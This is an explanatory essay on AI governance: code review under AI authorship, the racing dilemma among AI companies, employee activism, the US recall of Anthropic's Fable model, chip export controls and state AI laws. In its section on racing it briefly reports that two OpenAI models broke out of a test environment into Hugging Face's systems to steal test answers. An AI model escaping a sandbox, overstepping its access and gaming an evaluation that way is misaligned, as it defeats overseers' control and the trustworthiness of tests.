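AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Unless somebody instructs the model or checks its work, it therefore makes many decisions that engineers used to make while typing, such as how a program should handle missing data.

The best figures on what happens to checking when AI writes code come from a mid-sized company that sells business software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of *pull requests*, or proposed changes to the code, that they completed each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, and by then it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

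Output barely changed when the order was announced. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI, and reached about one and a half times its old level as they gained experience. The remaining growth reached all developers at once in early 2026, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of it came from AI. The order probably still mattered, because most developers took up the main AI tool in the wave of adoption that followed. An executive's decision and the habits of hundreds of developers produced the result together, and the researchers couldn't separate a direct effect of the order from other changes across the company.

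Reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share that received a substantive human review fell from 39% to 21%, and silent approvals doubled. If these figures cover the same period, they imply the following for every 100 pull requests at the start:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With substantive human review | 39 | 65 |
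| Without it | 61 | 245 |

People reviewed more code in total than before, and each reviewer did slightly more substantive reviews. But four times as many changes went through without a substantive human review. Software reviewed many of these changes, and within months of the order it was reviewing more pull requests than people were.

Code quality did not visibly collapse, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change went in, the developer responsible was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature for the same codebase. The researchers warn that such measures miss slow damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to fix later. Results from an ordinary software company also may not apply to a frontier AI company, where a subtle error might affect how the next model behaves.

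Models also make their small choices less independently than people do, so 100 copies of one model may all make a mistake that only a few of 100 engineers would make. A sentence in their shared instructions can correct that mistake in every copy or introduce a new one in all of them, much as a few lines did in Grok.

An engineer's influence therefore depends less on the code they write than on the instructions that models follow and the changes that people choose to inspect. A reviewer with time for ten more of the 245 pull requests could prevent a great deal of harm by picking those that affect safety tests or the training of the next model, but will achieve little by picking at random. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

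## What can AI companies choose under competition, and what can their employees change?

An engineer who knows which changes to inspect still needs time to inspect them, and at a frontier company that time depends partly on competitors. A company that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers, investors and staff to competitors that don't. Many people in the industry therefore say that they want everyone to be able to slow down together, but that nobody can do so alone.

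### The race as a game

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for them, with A's score first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B slows down, company A scores 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A scores 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing earns A one more point either way, and B is in the same position, so both race and score 1, though each would score 3 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies.

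A promise alone would not help, because each company would gain a point by breaking it. A promise that others can check is more useful. Suppose each company commits to slow down for as long as inspectors find the other doing the same, and to race otherwise. Let q be the chance that the inspectors catch a company that races in secret. A cheat who escapes scores 4, and one who gets caught ends up in an open race and scores 1. On average, cheating is worth

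4 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 4 − 3q,

while keeping the promise is worth 3. Cheating stops paying once q is above one third, so the inspectors don't have to be very good.

They do have to catch the cheat quickly. If it has built a lead by the time they catch it, and the lead makes the open race worth 2, then q must be above one half. If the lead makes the race worth 3, even certain detection gives no reason to be honest. This is a serious worry for AI because a company whose models do much of its research might turn a short secret lead into a long one.

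Some companies may have a weaker incentive to race. If A's leaders fear an accident so much that racing alone is worth only 2 to them, they prefer to slow down when B does (3 against 2) and to race when B races (1 against 0). They therefore only need enough confidence that B will slow down. If they think the probability of that is p, they expect 3p from slowing down and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from racing, so they slow down when p is above one half. This confidence is harder to reach with more companies. If there are five and a single racer spoils the slowdown, each company must trust all four others. If each of the four is 90% likely to slow down, the chance that all do is 0.9⁴, or 66%, which is above the threshold. If each is 80% likely, the chance falls to 41%, and the company races.

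Anthropic's description of its own position fits both games. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, quotes an essay in which the company expects that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so too. A company that privately preferred to race could safely write the same thing as long as nobody can verify a slowdown. Outsiders will learn much more from the offer once someone can verify one.

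The game also leaves out every choice between racing and slowing down. A company that is six months ahead can spend two months on testing and still be first. Companies can even stop for a while. In July 2026 two of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training. OpenAI did not wait for rivals to do the same. A pause to repair a fault sets a company back less than a lasting slowdown, so this example doesn't resolve the dilemma. But leaders who blame competition for a particular shortcut should be able to say roughly what their company would have lost by making the safer choice.

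### What the companies' own staff asked for

About a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of the leading AI companies described the dilemma in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement with 1,171 signatories in one early count. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI's acceleration of AI research. Their one request was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, the equivalent of the inspectors in the game.

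The AI workers who signed did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). People who disagree about whether AI is already moving too fast could therefore sign the same text.

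The signatories were not simply workers petitioning their bosses. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Among everyone else, signing was far from universal. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count from the evening of 28 July, the day the statement came out:

| Company | Signatories | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Share |
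|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares are too uncertain to show what most employees thought, because LinkedIn profiles are a rough measure of who works where and the count came within hours of publication. The names matter more for the reason John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave for signing. He wrote that the statement helps to establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Unlike Granovetter's rioters, who could see who had already joined, employees of rival companies usually can't see one another's doubts, and a public list makes some of those doubts visible.

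*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan 2026) reported on the day that OpenAI and Anthropic had both officially endorsed the statement. Critics attacked it from opposite sides. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could wipe out humanity, thought it played down the danger. The AI Daily Brief lists complaints that the companies wanted rules that would favour them, that they were naive about China, and that they were asking Washington to stop work they could in theory stop themselves. The last complaint is only partly right. Each company can stop its own work, but in the prisoner's dilemma it loses if it stops while the others continue. The companies could stop together without Washington only if they could check on one another and it were legal for them to make such an agreement.

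The companies moved closer to such an agreement in September. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, responded favourably the same day. OpenAI's head of global policy said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. OpenAI was also backing two bills that would require AI companies to undergo independent audits.

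It is hard to say how much of this the statement caused. The Hugging Face breach had alarmed the same people a few days earlier, and some of the executives who acted in September had signed in July. President Trump at first rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a conspiracy. He later announced an AI task force but gave few details.

### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

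On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they allege that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to a deal among competitors that would give subscribers less for their money. They want to represent every paying subscriber in the country. They cite *Pacing the Frontier* as a sign that the coordination had begun months earlier.

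The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing with each other to slow down. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. If a court accepted their view, any company could still slow down alone and lose the race, but companies would need the government's permission to slow down together, which could keep any of them from falling behind the others.

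The complaint has some merit. Antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to offer customers less, and a cartel could easily call such an agreement a safety measure. But the plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and similar public statements are not normally enough. The July statement may also be weak evidence, because its signatories made a joint request to the government, and American courts give such requests broad protection.

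AI companies' lawyers have to advise on whether working together on safety breaks antitrust law long before a court decides. In April 2026 the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he didn't want AI companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). A Lawfare contributor argues that real or perceived uncertainty about the law already discourages the companies from working together on safety. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the work could start without one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

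### Who decides inside a company?

Within each company, a few people hold the formal power. At Anthropic, co-founders still fill several of the top posts, including chief executive and chief science officer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of the board.

Because of the trust, Anthropic's leaders could accept a slow, unprofitable year with less fear of being replaced by shareholders than leaders at most companies. They would still face pressure from rivals, customers and lenders. If companies resemble the countries that Jones and Olken studied, the founders' judgement matters more when the trust restrains them less. So far, the trust has not publicly overruled them.

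Employees have almost no part in this structure. Whatever power they have comes from the work that they could stop doing.

Employees may have considerable power. In Brookings' *Researchers United*, written soon after Donald Trump returned to office, a venture capitalist argues that people who care about the future of AI should pay less attention to chief executives and more to the staff who build it. He reasons that companies have to listen to staff they would struggle to replace. An "accomplished AI technologist" once told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a leading model. The number has grown since, but few people can extend what the best models do, and the most sought-after researchers earn $5 million a year or more. He adds that staff often see risks sooner than executives and have less reason to put the share price first.

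He has invested in AI for more than a decade, so he knows these people well, and he may profit when they leave to found companies. He concedes that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone, leaders control the budgets, and people who resign in protest make room for others "often with similar ideas".

People without investments to promote also provide evidence that talent is scarce. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), three US senators, complained to antitrust officials that large technology companies were avoiding scrutiny by hiring smaller competitors' "star talent" and licensing their technology instead of buying the companies outright. These deals show how much companies will pay for certain people, but those people may still have no say in what the company does. A researcher with millions of dollars in unvested stock also has a strong reason to keep quiet.

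A simple rule helps to separate pay from influence. A company that cares only about money should give in to its staff if

chance that they leave × loss if they leave > cost of giving in.

Scarce skills raise the loss, and a good offer from elsewhere raises the chance. The rule explains much of what happened at Google, though it leaves out shame, loyalty and honest persuasion, which can also influence executives.

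### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone footage. By April 2018 more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the total later reached about 4,000. They wanted him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". About a dozen people resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later Google published a set of AI principles and promised in them not to design AI for weapons.

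The head of Google's cloud business had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. Suppose it costs Google $200,000 to replace an engineer, an invented but plausible figure. Losing all 4,000 signatories would cost $800 million, and even a 2% chance of that is an expected loss of $16 million, more than the whole contract. But internal emails obtained by reporters suggested that such work might grow to $250 million a year. The expected loss would exceed one year of that revenue only if the chance of losing everyone were above 31%. The protest was strong partly because the business was still small.

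Google faced pressure over its reputation as well as from its staff. Its executives had worried about newspaper coverage of the contract months before the letter was written, and they might have dropped the contract to protect the company's reputation. But they kept it through the first weeks of bad publicity and gave it up after the resignations.

The victory changed Google more than it changed the Pentagon, which continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. Its effect on Google also faded. The company fired dozens of employees in April 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with Israel's government, and in February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons from its principles. Its executives said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. In 2018, engineers who objected to military work could threaten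 to join a competitor that didn't do it. That threat was weaker by 2025, because leading competitors OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all allowed some military uses of their models.

### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had the legal right to do this, and their non-profit's stated duty was to humanity, not to investors. By Monday evening, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the whole board resign and that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, return. They said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had promised all of them jobs.

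Altman was back as chief executive within two days. The new board kept only one of the directors who had been there when he was dismissed. He didn't get his board seat back at first, and he agreed to an investigation.

This episode is the strongest evidence for the venture capitalist's view, and he cites it himself. More than 90% of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and the board would have been left with almost no employees. Microsoft and other investors were also pressing for Altman's return. They had failed over the weekend, before the letter existed, which suggests that the letter added something. But it worked largely because of Microsoft's job offers, so the staff's influence is hard to separate from Microsoft's.

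The signatories' motives are uncertain as well. Many admired Altman, and many held shares they were about to sell in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and might have collapsed without him. When almost everyone in an office has signed, the last few may sign because refusing has become awkward, as Granovetter's model would predict.

The Brookings author expects powerful employees to make AI safer. At OpenAI, employees used their power to reverse a decision by the board, which was supposed to restrain the chief executive. Whether that made AI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the board had good reasons, and people who know the company well still disagree about that.

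### A donation and three dismissals

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were early supporters of Leading the Future, a US political fund (a super PAC) that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry. The fund had said that the couple would give $25 million of their own money in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI employees criticised the gifts as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation. In June 2026 Brockman told them on Slack that he felt terrible that the fund had become "so much of a distraction for people here", and that he had no plans to give more "at this time".

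Lovely (2026) credits the staff in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. Yildirim gives more weight to the public, which had turned against AI and data centres and made the fund embarrassing for anyone associated with it.

The fund had expected the second gift by the end of March, so Brockman was already late when he wrote the message, and something may have been holding him back before June. The donations of more than $200,000 that OpenAI employees announced for a rival fund in July came too late to influence his decision, as did an open letter against the fund from about 100 Democratic campaign workers in September. But the donations may have helped to keep him from changing his mind. His own explanation mentions his colleagues, but he was writing to them. Most likely, public anger made the gifts a problem inside OpenAI, and staff complaints then made that problem hard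 for him to ignore.

This was an easy concession for OpenAI. Brockman kept $25 million, the company lost nothing, and its model development wasn't delayed. Leading the Future also had plenty of other money, including $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

The dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn shows employees in a much weaker position. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said that it had parted with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni because they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company insisted the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details. Korbak and Balesni had been among the main contributors to the 2025 warning about monitoring what models write while they reason.

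The three gave their own version in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*:

- Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that investigated the Hugging Face breach with OpenAI's agreement. The letter says that he tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they then stood, and that the investigation needed close contact with outsiders to build trust.
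- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He said that senior people knew about this and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang still had access to an executive's email, which she had needed for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

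Korbak also wrote on X, ABC News reports, that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In the letter, all three denied being the source of a press leak about OpenAI's model designs. They also asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to give outside auditors access like that of employees, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

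Outsiders can't settle who is right. OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish, and the researchers naturally describe their own conduct in the best light. Their account casts some doubt on the word "clear", because they write that the company was still developing its policies on the investigation while they worked on it. Balesni believes OpenAI put its near-term corporate interests before safety. But even if the company was only enforcing rules about confidential information, the dismissals may have made other employees more cautious.

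Under Granovetter's threshold model, if three people who speak up early leave, and caution leads several colleagues to wait for one or two more people before speaking, the next protest may stop at a single person. The three researchers say their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. Nobody has measured this, and the opposite is also possible, since dismissals sometimes provoke a protest.

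### When staff pressure works

Across the four episodes, staff seem to do better when the company would struggle to replace them, when they can credibly threaten to leave for a rival, and when they ask for something specific that leaders can later undo.

| Episode | Hard to replace? | Credible exit to a rival? | Specific, reversible demand? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | As a group | Yes | Contract yes, permanent ban no | Contract ended, pledge lasted under seven years |
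| Altman's return, 2023 | Nearly the whole company | Yes, with jobs for all | Yes | Most demands met in two days |
| Brockman's donation, 2026 | As a group | No known threat to leave | Yes | Second gift not made |
| Dismissed researchers, 2026 | As specialists, but only three people | Too late, they had already gone | Partly | OpenAI defended the dismissals |

Four cases can't prove a rule, particularly when all of them made the news. Executives may often give way in private to a few engineers before anyone writes a letter, and other engineers may object once, be refused, and drop it. The Brookings argument does need one correction in light of the table. Scarce skills protected hundreds of people acting together much better than they protected three, even though the three were leading experts in their field. Brockman's case also suggests that staff don't need to threaten to leave if they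 ask for something the company can easily grant.

If a concession is easy to reverse, leaders may reverse it once the protesters have moved on. Staff could instead ask for something harder to withdraw quietly, such as a seat on the board or a published rule that a named group must approve any change, though they would probably meet more resistance.

Competition gives these employees much of their power, because they can credibly threaten to leave for a rival. But it also makes slowing down the hardest demand for a company to meet. A company can drop a small contract or bring back a popular chief executive and still develop AI as fast as before, but if it slows down alone to keep its staff, it risks losing to the rivals they might otherwise have joined. A demand to slow down is therefore more promising when employees of several companies make it together, on the condition that rivals verifiably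 slow down too. *Pacing the Frontier* came close to this, but its signatories addressed their request to the US government, which alone could offer the companies both inspectors with legal powers and protection from antitrust suits.

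## Which government choices change the course of AI?

In June 2026, the US government took two AI models off the market with a letter, six weeks before staff at AI companies asked it for tools to pace AI. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while only selected cybersecurity partners could use Mythos. On 12 June, Anthropic received the letter from the Commerce Department and disabled both models for every customer.

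### The letter of 12 June

Commerce can use an "is informed" notice to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. The June letter was such a notice. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere access to the models (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the danger, and that one narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling such a widely used product. The company had an obvious interest in objecting, but it also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a clear and fair law.

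The legal basis for the controls was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, yet applied the letter to foreign nationals from every country. Under the export rules, a company can "export" technology by releasing it to a foreigner in the United States. But a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights. Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival can train its own model on millions of these answers, a danger that Anthropic itself has often warned about. The rules give that reply little support, because they don't count giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week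 later.

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that seemed to rule out such a measure. One section invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before they release them to other partners, and adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the letter a stark contradiction of the order. The letter contradicted the order's spirit but not its text, because the disclaimer covers only what that section authorises, and a later clause preserves every power that departments already have by law. Commerce relied on one of those powers, under the Export Control Reform Act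 of 2018.

Customers lost Fable for less than three weeks, but several effects lasted longer. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to cooperate on protocols for its future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick added that he could reimpose them. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it launched the model widely only after officials had approved. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic. That may be why OpenAI agreed, but it was already showing its models to the government and might have agreed anyway.

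Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that potential customers, especially in Europe, now want a backup in case the US government cuts off their access again. Many are considering open models, which they can run on their own machines. The best of these are Chinese, and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. An order meant to keep a dangerous ability from foreigners may have pushed some of them towards models that are harder to control.

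The letter was decisive for access to Fable in June. The wider change, in which American companies wait for official approval before a major launch, came from several acts: the executive order, the letter, the request to OpenAI, and a framework for testing models that officials finished in August. Center for American Progress writes that "no single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one." The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the other side of American politics. Its author had expected a licensing regime since the day Trump signed the order, before the letter was sent. If he was right, the letter sped up a change that was already coming.

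### Four years of chip controls

The controls on AI chips have lasted much longer and involve far more people. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the rules define these chips by performance and also cover chipmaking equipment, notably the Dutch company ASML's machines for printing the finest circuits.

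When a rule sets a performance limit, manufacturers know exactly what they may still sell. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was very powerful and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia, the leading maker, reduced the data rate to 400 and sold the modified chip in China as the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). The Commerce Department closed this gap in October 2023 and added further restrictions in 2024.

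In January 2025 President Biden's administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports country by country and, for the first time, put the weights of advanced models on the list of controlled items. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before its main obligations took effect. It promised a replacement but had not issued one by August 2026. The repeal affected the Fable case a year later, when Commerce relied on a strained reading of "release". Keeping model weights on the list might have given it a firmer legal basis. The administration has also relaxed controls on Nvidia's powerful H200 chip, part of what Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and mercurial" policy.

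Researchers disagree about what the controls have achieved, partly because they measure different things. The effect on chips looks large. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that even if Huawei, China's main producer, made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese AI companies have less computing power than their American rivals. He blamed the controls, but also weaker Chinese chips and much less capital.

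The effect on models looks smaller. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US government commission on China, Luong (2026) finds that Chinese laboratories innovate close to the frontier despite their shortage of chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that the controls had hindered innovation. Affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. This is weak evidence that the controls failed, since a company that has lost its suppliers has to spend more on research just to replace them. It is also impossible to observe how good Chinese models would be if their makers had been free to buy any chip.

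Both findings can be true. Suppose an American laboratory has 100 units of computing power and a Chinese one has 20. The Chinese engineers learn to get twice as much from every chip, so they work as if they had 40. They publish the method, as Chinese laboratories often do, and the American laboratory copies it and works as if it had 200. The lead is five to one again, but the Chinese laboratory can now build anything that used to need 40 units. Chip controls are therefore better at preserving a lead than at keeping a particular ability out of China for good.

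The effect of relaxing the controls also depended on the Chinese government. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, Lutnick said on 22 April 2026 that Nvidia had not sold any there, because the Chinese government had not let companies buy them.

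### How three states wrote a national rule

Congress has repeatedly failed to agree on a general law for frontier AI, so states have written most of the rules. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and hire outside auditors every year. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report recommended more openness from the companies. A year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53.

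| Law | Takes effect | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Independent audits every year, starting in 2028 |

The Illinois law is the first state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Newsom's 2024 veto of an audit requirement was decisive for California at the time, but it only delayed the idea, and the Illinois legislature passed a requirement less than two years later.

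Where two states regulate the same thing, the stricter rule determines what a company does. For example, a company that has a system for reporting incidents to New York within 72 hours can easily meet California's 15-day deadline. A fourth state that copied California would therefore change almost nothing, but one that required something new could change how every leading American company works, because a company that trains one model for the whole country can't easily audit it only for Illinois. Overlap also protects the rules from repeal, since companies would still have to publish a framework under New York's law if California repealed its own.

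However, the laws leave much to the companies. California requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the company decides what the framework says. A company with low standards can therefore obey the law by publishing those standards and following them. Illinois's audits may help if the auditors are willing to criticise the companies that pay them.

### The attempts to override the states

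Many technology companies and their allies in Congress want a single federal rule, or none, in place of state laws. The US constitution lets Congress override state law, a power called *pre-emption*. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws on AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, later wrote on X that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no because of it. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill that day, though party leaders would probably have dropped the clause or found another vote.

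In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the proposed ban on state AI regulation to federal broadband money and negotiated a shorter version with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican. Blackburn then withdrew her support, and on 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin overstates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once his defeat was certain.

Supporters tried again that autumn, in a defence bill, and failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funds from states that kept them. But a president cannot overturn a state law; only Congress or the courts can. Illinois adopted SB 315 seven months after the order, and The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration for the companies its law covers.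 The order may still have discouraged legislators elsewhere from proposing laws, but that is much harder to observe.

### Officials who make the rule they apply

A law or an order takes effect through the people who carry it out. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers and welfare workers. They have too little time for their cases, and their rules rarely fit a case exactly, so they develop routines and shortcuts. Lipsky argued that these routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

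When someone in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, reports that a child may be in danger, software estimates the risk from county records, and a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues studied four years of these decisions in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The screeners reduced the gap to 9% by looking at the whole situation and adjusting for what they thought the software got wrong.

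The 20% is hypothetical because the county never meant the algorithm to decide alone, and a smaller gap doesn't prove that the screeners picked the right children. But De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that screeners were less likely to follow the software when a fault made it show the wrong score, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to overrule it. One screener affects a few families a day, but a habit that most screeners share changes how the county treats a whole group of people, without any county official ordering it.

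Senior officials have the same kind of discretion over frontier models. Trump's June order tells officials to develop classified tests and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide, after consulting others, which models the government wants to see early. The order doesn't specify how capable those models must be. The government finished the testing framework in August but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models it covers. Without the text, they can't check whether officials treat companies alike.

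Governments also shape AI as customers. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Budget officials had to turn these principles into guidance, and contracting staff have to turn the guidance into terms that a supplier can meet. If a company changes its main model instead of maintaining a separate one for the government, a contracting officer's wording could affect what the public reads.

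A dispute over contract terms can also escalate well beyond the contract. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk", which in effect barred defence contractors from using its technology, and the dispute went to two federal courts, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects that the June letter continued this feud and had little to do with the model's dangers. This is unproven, and the Center for American Progress, though very critical of the letter, accepts that another administration might have done the same.

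Staffing and enforcement get less attention than any of this, but chip controls depend on them. To enforce the controls, officials must be able to check who uses a chip after its sale and whether a buyer in a third country has passed it on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the controls themselves give officials no way to do either, and the American Action Forum says officials cannot track chips at scale.

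Suppose a smuggler makes $2 million on each shipment that gets through, and loses the profit and pays a $10 million fine on each one that inspectors catch. Each inspector can trace 1% of shipments. With 16 inspectors, the smuggler gains an average of $80,000 per shipment (0.84 × 2 − 0.16 × 10 = 0.08). With 17, the smuggler loses an average of $40,000. If every smuggler faces these sums and cares only about money, the trade stops only when the seventeenth inspector is hired. Real smugglers vary, so each new inspector would reduce smuggling more gradually, but a budget official who cuts a few inspectors could still undo much of what a president announced.

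### Speed, reversal, legitimacy and compliance

The June letter took effect within hours. The process that began with Newsom's veto will have taken more than three years to reach the first audit that Illinois requires, and companies replace their leading models several times in that period. In an emergency, only the letter would be fast enough to help. But acting that quickly leaves less time to check the evidence. Anthropic spent the two weeks after the letter testing the reported technique on other models, and found that several less capable ones could identify the same software flaws. If that is correct, a slower procedure might have established it before anyone lost access.

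A letter is also the easiest of these acts to reverse formally, since the official who signed it can withdraw it. But withdrawing it may not undo its effects, because European buyers who began looking for alternatives in June did not have to stop on 1 July. The states' rules are harder to undo, since opponents have to persuade three legislatures, or Congress, or the courts. Companies can therefore depend on the rules, but a bad rule would also be hard to remove.

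The letter has the weakest claim to legitimacy. Commerce sent it in secret and without a hearing, under a law that may not cover the case. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president temporary power to restrict a model, provided that the government discloses its use and courts can review it. State legislators debated and voted in public, but voters in Texas had no say in what California requires of a model that Texans use. This is the best argument for a federal law, but it doesn't justify overriding the states before there is one. Call screeners and contracting officers are unelected, and citizens depend on supervisors, appeals and published guidance to limit their discretion.

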